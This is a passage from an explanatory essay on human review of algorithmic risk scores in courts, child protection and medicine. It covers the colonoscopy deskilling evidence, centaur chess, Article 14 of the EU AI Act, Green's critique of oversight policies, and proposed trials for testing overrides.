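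Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to find such a fault. Allegheny County's workers reviewed every report, and their independent judgement protected some families from wrong scores, but the fault lasted for more than a year. A clerk who noticed that the share of high scores had halved within a week could have reported the problem without assessing any individual family.

### When the model can read what the reviewer reads

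A reviewer's best reason to override a score is information the model lacks, and she has less of it when the model can read the same case notes and images. The bail score in the opening example had no field for the sister's promise, but a language model could read a transcript of the hearing. The Colorado score used nothing from the caller's report, so the screening teams could add that information themselves. A model that also read the report would probably predict better, but the teams could no longer treat the report as separate evidence and might count it twice.

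As an algorithm improves, the person may have little left to add. In the earlier forecasting example, the person's and the score's errors had a correlation of 0.3, and the best weight on the person's estimate was 0.23. If a new model halves the score's error and nothing else changes, the best weight falls to 0.01. A judge who still averaged the two estimates equally would have an error variance nearly three times that of the score alone.

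Some facts are recorded only because someone asks a defendant why he missed court, notices that a patient is short of breath, or opens a family's kitchen cupboards. People may therefore remain useful for gathering facts even after a formula becomes better at combining them, as the pathologists were in the Hodgkin's disease study. This work doesn't require the power to override the score, since a caseworker who finds a mistake in a family's record can correct it and have the score recalculated.

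### Attention and skill

A reviewer who checks 20 cases a day will see about four errors a day if the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and about one a week if it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, she still has to study every case closely, but she will nearly always find nothing wrong and will get little practice at recognising errors. Reviewers may not have time for close study. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

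If the reviewer approves everything without looking, average accuracy doesn't fall, because she makes none of the algorithm's decisions worse. But the agency is paying her for a check she no longer does.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments on attention. In one, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopies when AI was looking for polyps. In the other, readers of mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Budzyń and colleagues call these experiments early-stage and say clinical studies should confirm them.

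A study at four Polish centres asked whether doctors get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

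In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterward. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and they did almost half of their examinations in the second period without AI. If the program did cause the decline, regular practice without it wasn't enough to prevent it.

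There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

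The results with the program switched on support this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than the same doctors had found them without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. In a separate trial, the same program had raised detection by about a fifth. There may have been fewer adenomas to find in the second period, or doctors may have become less attentive even with the program on.

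The decline was also uneven. Among the five women doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The rate fell most at centres where it started high, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change.

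Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish result therefore gives hospitals a reason to test for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish that AI causes it.

If AI does weaken unaided skill, it also distorts comparisons of people's performance with and without AI. Doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before the program arrived. Afterward, it was 22.4% without the program and 25.3% with it. Someone who saw only the last two figures would conclude that the program helped.

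### What happened to human help in chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with improving algorithms. Top players competed with computer help in León, Spain, from 1998 to 2002, according to the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Later tournaments, known as freestyle chess, were open to anyone. doc.surf's *Advanced chess* describes how an amateur with expertise in chess software won one of them against grandmasters. The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded from the 2005 freestyle results that a weak player who used a computer well could beat a strong player who used one less well.

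Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that once people were no longer better than programs at choosing moves, their contribution to centaur chess was usually to decide which program to follow when several disagreed. For years, the programs were so strong that this choice no longer helped. It became useful again when programs with very different designs appeared, but by then another program could make it at least as well as a person.

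The change took some time, and its date is uncertain. *AI in Chess* (2026), a personal website, says the human-plus-computer era ended in about 2014. But in correspondence chess, where players have far longer to think, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an article about a 2018 collection of games, still credits people with a share of the research into openings.

Courts deal with hidden facts, a changing population and missing outcomes. Chess has none of these problems. Players and programs both see the whole board, so neither has private information. The rules don't change, and every game ends with a known result, so programs can learn from enormous numbers of games.

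Some errors in court predictions are also unavoidable. A defendant may miss his hearing because his car breaks down, and no model can predict that from his file. A bail score may therefore never be right 95% of the time, however good the software becomes. The strictest limits in the table are more likely to apply to reading medical images, where the answer already exists when the algorithm makes its prediction. A judge can't foresee the breakdown either, so these unavoidable errors don't mean she has more to add in bail cases.

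### Four purposes of a human reviewer

A chess player wants to win, whether alone or with a computer, but a person who oversees an algorithm in a court or hospital can serve at least four purposes. Comparisons of accuracy test only one of them.

That first purpose is to predict better in individual cases, by overriding the score when she knows something important that it leaves out.

The second purpose of human oversight is to detect failures of the whole system, such as missing data or a new group of patients for whom the score works badly. Overseers should be judged by how quickly they find a fault and how many people it has affected by then. They could do this well by watching totals and checking a random sample, even if their own predictions were worse than the algorithm's.

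Third, people have to choose the system's aims. They must decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date, and whether a court should be more lenient towards a 20-year-old. A legislature or an agency can settle many of these questions for all cases at once by choosing the outcome to predict and the cutoff. Others may still need to be decided case by case, such as whether to show mercy to a man with a dying parent.

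The last purpose of human oversight is to hear the person affected. A man whose file wrongly lists two missed court dates needs someone with the power to correct it. Many people would also say he deserves a hearing before a court jails him, even if nothing he says changes the decision. Data on the accuracy of predictions can't settle whether he deserves that hearing.

The four jobs can be divided. A judge could hear the defendant, correct his file and leave the prediction to the score, while a separate team looks for faults in the algorithm. If the court lets her override the score because it values the hearing, it should know how much accuracy is lost, if any, even if the loss may be justified.

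### What Article 14 expects from people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system.

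When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate for police, migration or border authorities can exempt them.

The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, set new dates for the high-risk rules. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in the administration of justice. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency can't avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision, because in the Commission's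 view human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

Article 14 covers two of the four purposes well. The power to override concerns individual cases, while noticing anomalies and stopping the system concern its failures. But it lists what people must be able to do without requiring anyone to show that their decisions improve as a result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

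Assigning responsibility is also difficult. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A company that sells a risk score can warn judges not to rely on it too much, but the company can't decide how many cases a court gives each judge in a morning.

Article 14 also warns only about automation bias, not automation neglect, although neglect hurt performance at least as much in several of the experiments with doctors. For those using CORA, for instance, rejecting its right answers did more harm than accepting its wrong ones. A reviewer warned only about relying too much on an algorithm may override it more often. If the algorithm is accurate, most of the additional overrides would probably be mistakes.

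### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that they rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people can't do reliably. Checking an algorithm can be harder than making a prediction, because the reviewer has to assess the case and also judge whether the algorithm got it wrong.

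The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a legal requirement for human review allows an agency to adopt a poor algorithm and reassure the public that a person checks every decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the reviewer, who may never have had a realistic chance of catching the error.

Green wants agencies to consider how much discretion a decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight. The public could then review and reject the plan. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone, and if reviewers can't correct a bad algorithm, the remedy may be not to use it.

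US policy seems to be moving towards the rules he criticises. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to new state legislation.

The Colorado trial is later evidence that people can use a score well, but it only partly answers Green. The score came with no recommended decision, so the teams used it as one more fact about the family rather than checking an algorithm's decisions. The Dane County judge saw recommendations, but may have outperformed them only because they were too harsh. Neither result shows that an average official can pick out the few errors an accurate algorithm makes.

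The first flaw Green identifies also matters less when the purpose of a review is to hear from the person affected. An official doesn't need to outperform an algorithm to listen to an explanation or correct a date of birth, but she needs enough time and authority to act on what she learns. A policy that only requires her signature doesn't provide that time or authority.

### The case for keeping review, and how to test it

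The best argument for keeping human review is uncertainty about the algorithm. The 1% limit applies only if the algorithm is right 99% of the time on an agency's own cases. Courts and child protection agencies can rarely establish that, because they never see the outcomes of many cases. A statewide algorithm also makes the same mistake everywhere, whereas 60 judges tend to make different ones. And an agency that dismisses its experienced reviewers can't quickly replace them if it later finds that the algorithm has failed.

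These reasons for caution don't justify letting every reviewer override every score. Review takes time and reverses some correct decisions. It may also reassure people who would otherwise demand a better algorithm.

An agency that keeps overrides because it expects them to improve predictions should record each one and count how often they turn out right. It should count overrides towards leniency and towards harshness separately, and weight the errors by their harm. This takes more cases as the algorithm improves. Suppose an algorithm is right 99% of the time and a reviewer overrides it in 1% of cases. It takes about 200 overrides to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, and the reviewer would have to see about 20,000 cases to make that many.

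An agency that wants to end case-by-case review should have to show how accurate the algorithm is on the agency's own recent cases, including for different groups of people. It would also need another way to detect faults and hear complaints.

Where the law allows, a court could compare the two choices directly in a randomised trial. It might randomly assign half of its cases to judges who see the score and can override it, and decide the other half by score alone, with a cutoff that detains the same share of people. Suppose each half has 10,000 defendants and detains 2,000 of them. If 1,200 people then miss court in the half with judges and 1,040 in the half without, the judges' overrides made predictions worse. Because cases are assigned at random, as in Dane County, the court doesn't need to know what any detained person would have done.

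The other purposes would need different tests. To test fault detection, an agency could put wrong data into dummy cases and time how long it takes someone to notice. To learn what hearings contribute, it could count how often they lead to a correction in someone's file and how often the correction changes the decision, though these counts would capture only part of the hearings' value.

A trial can't measure how bad a needless detention is, so an agency has to judge for itself how much weight to give each of the two kinds of error. It should publish those weights before it looks at the results. Otherwise, it could choose weights that favour the arrangement it already prefers.
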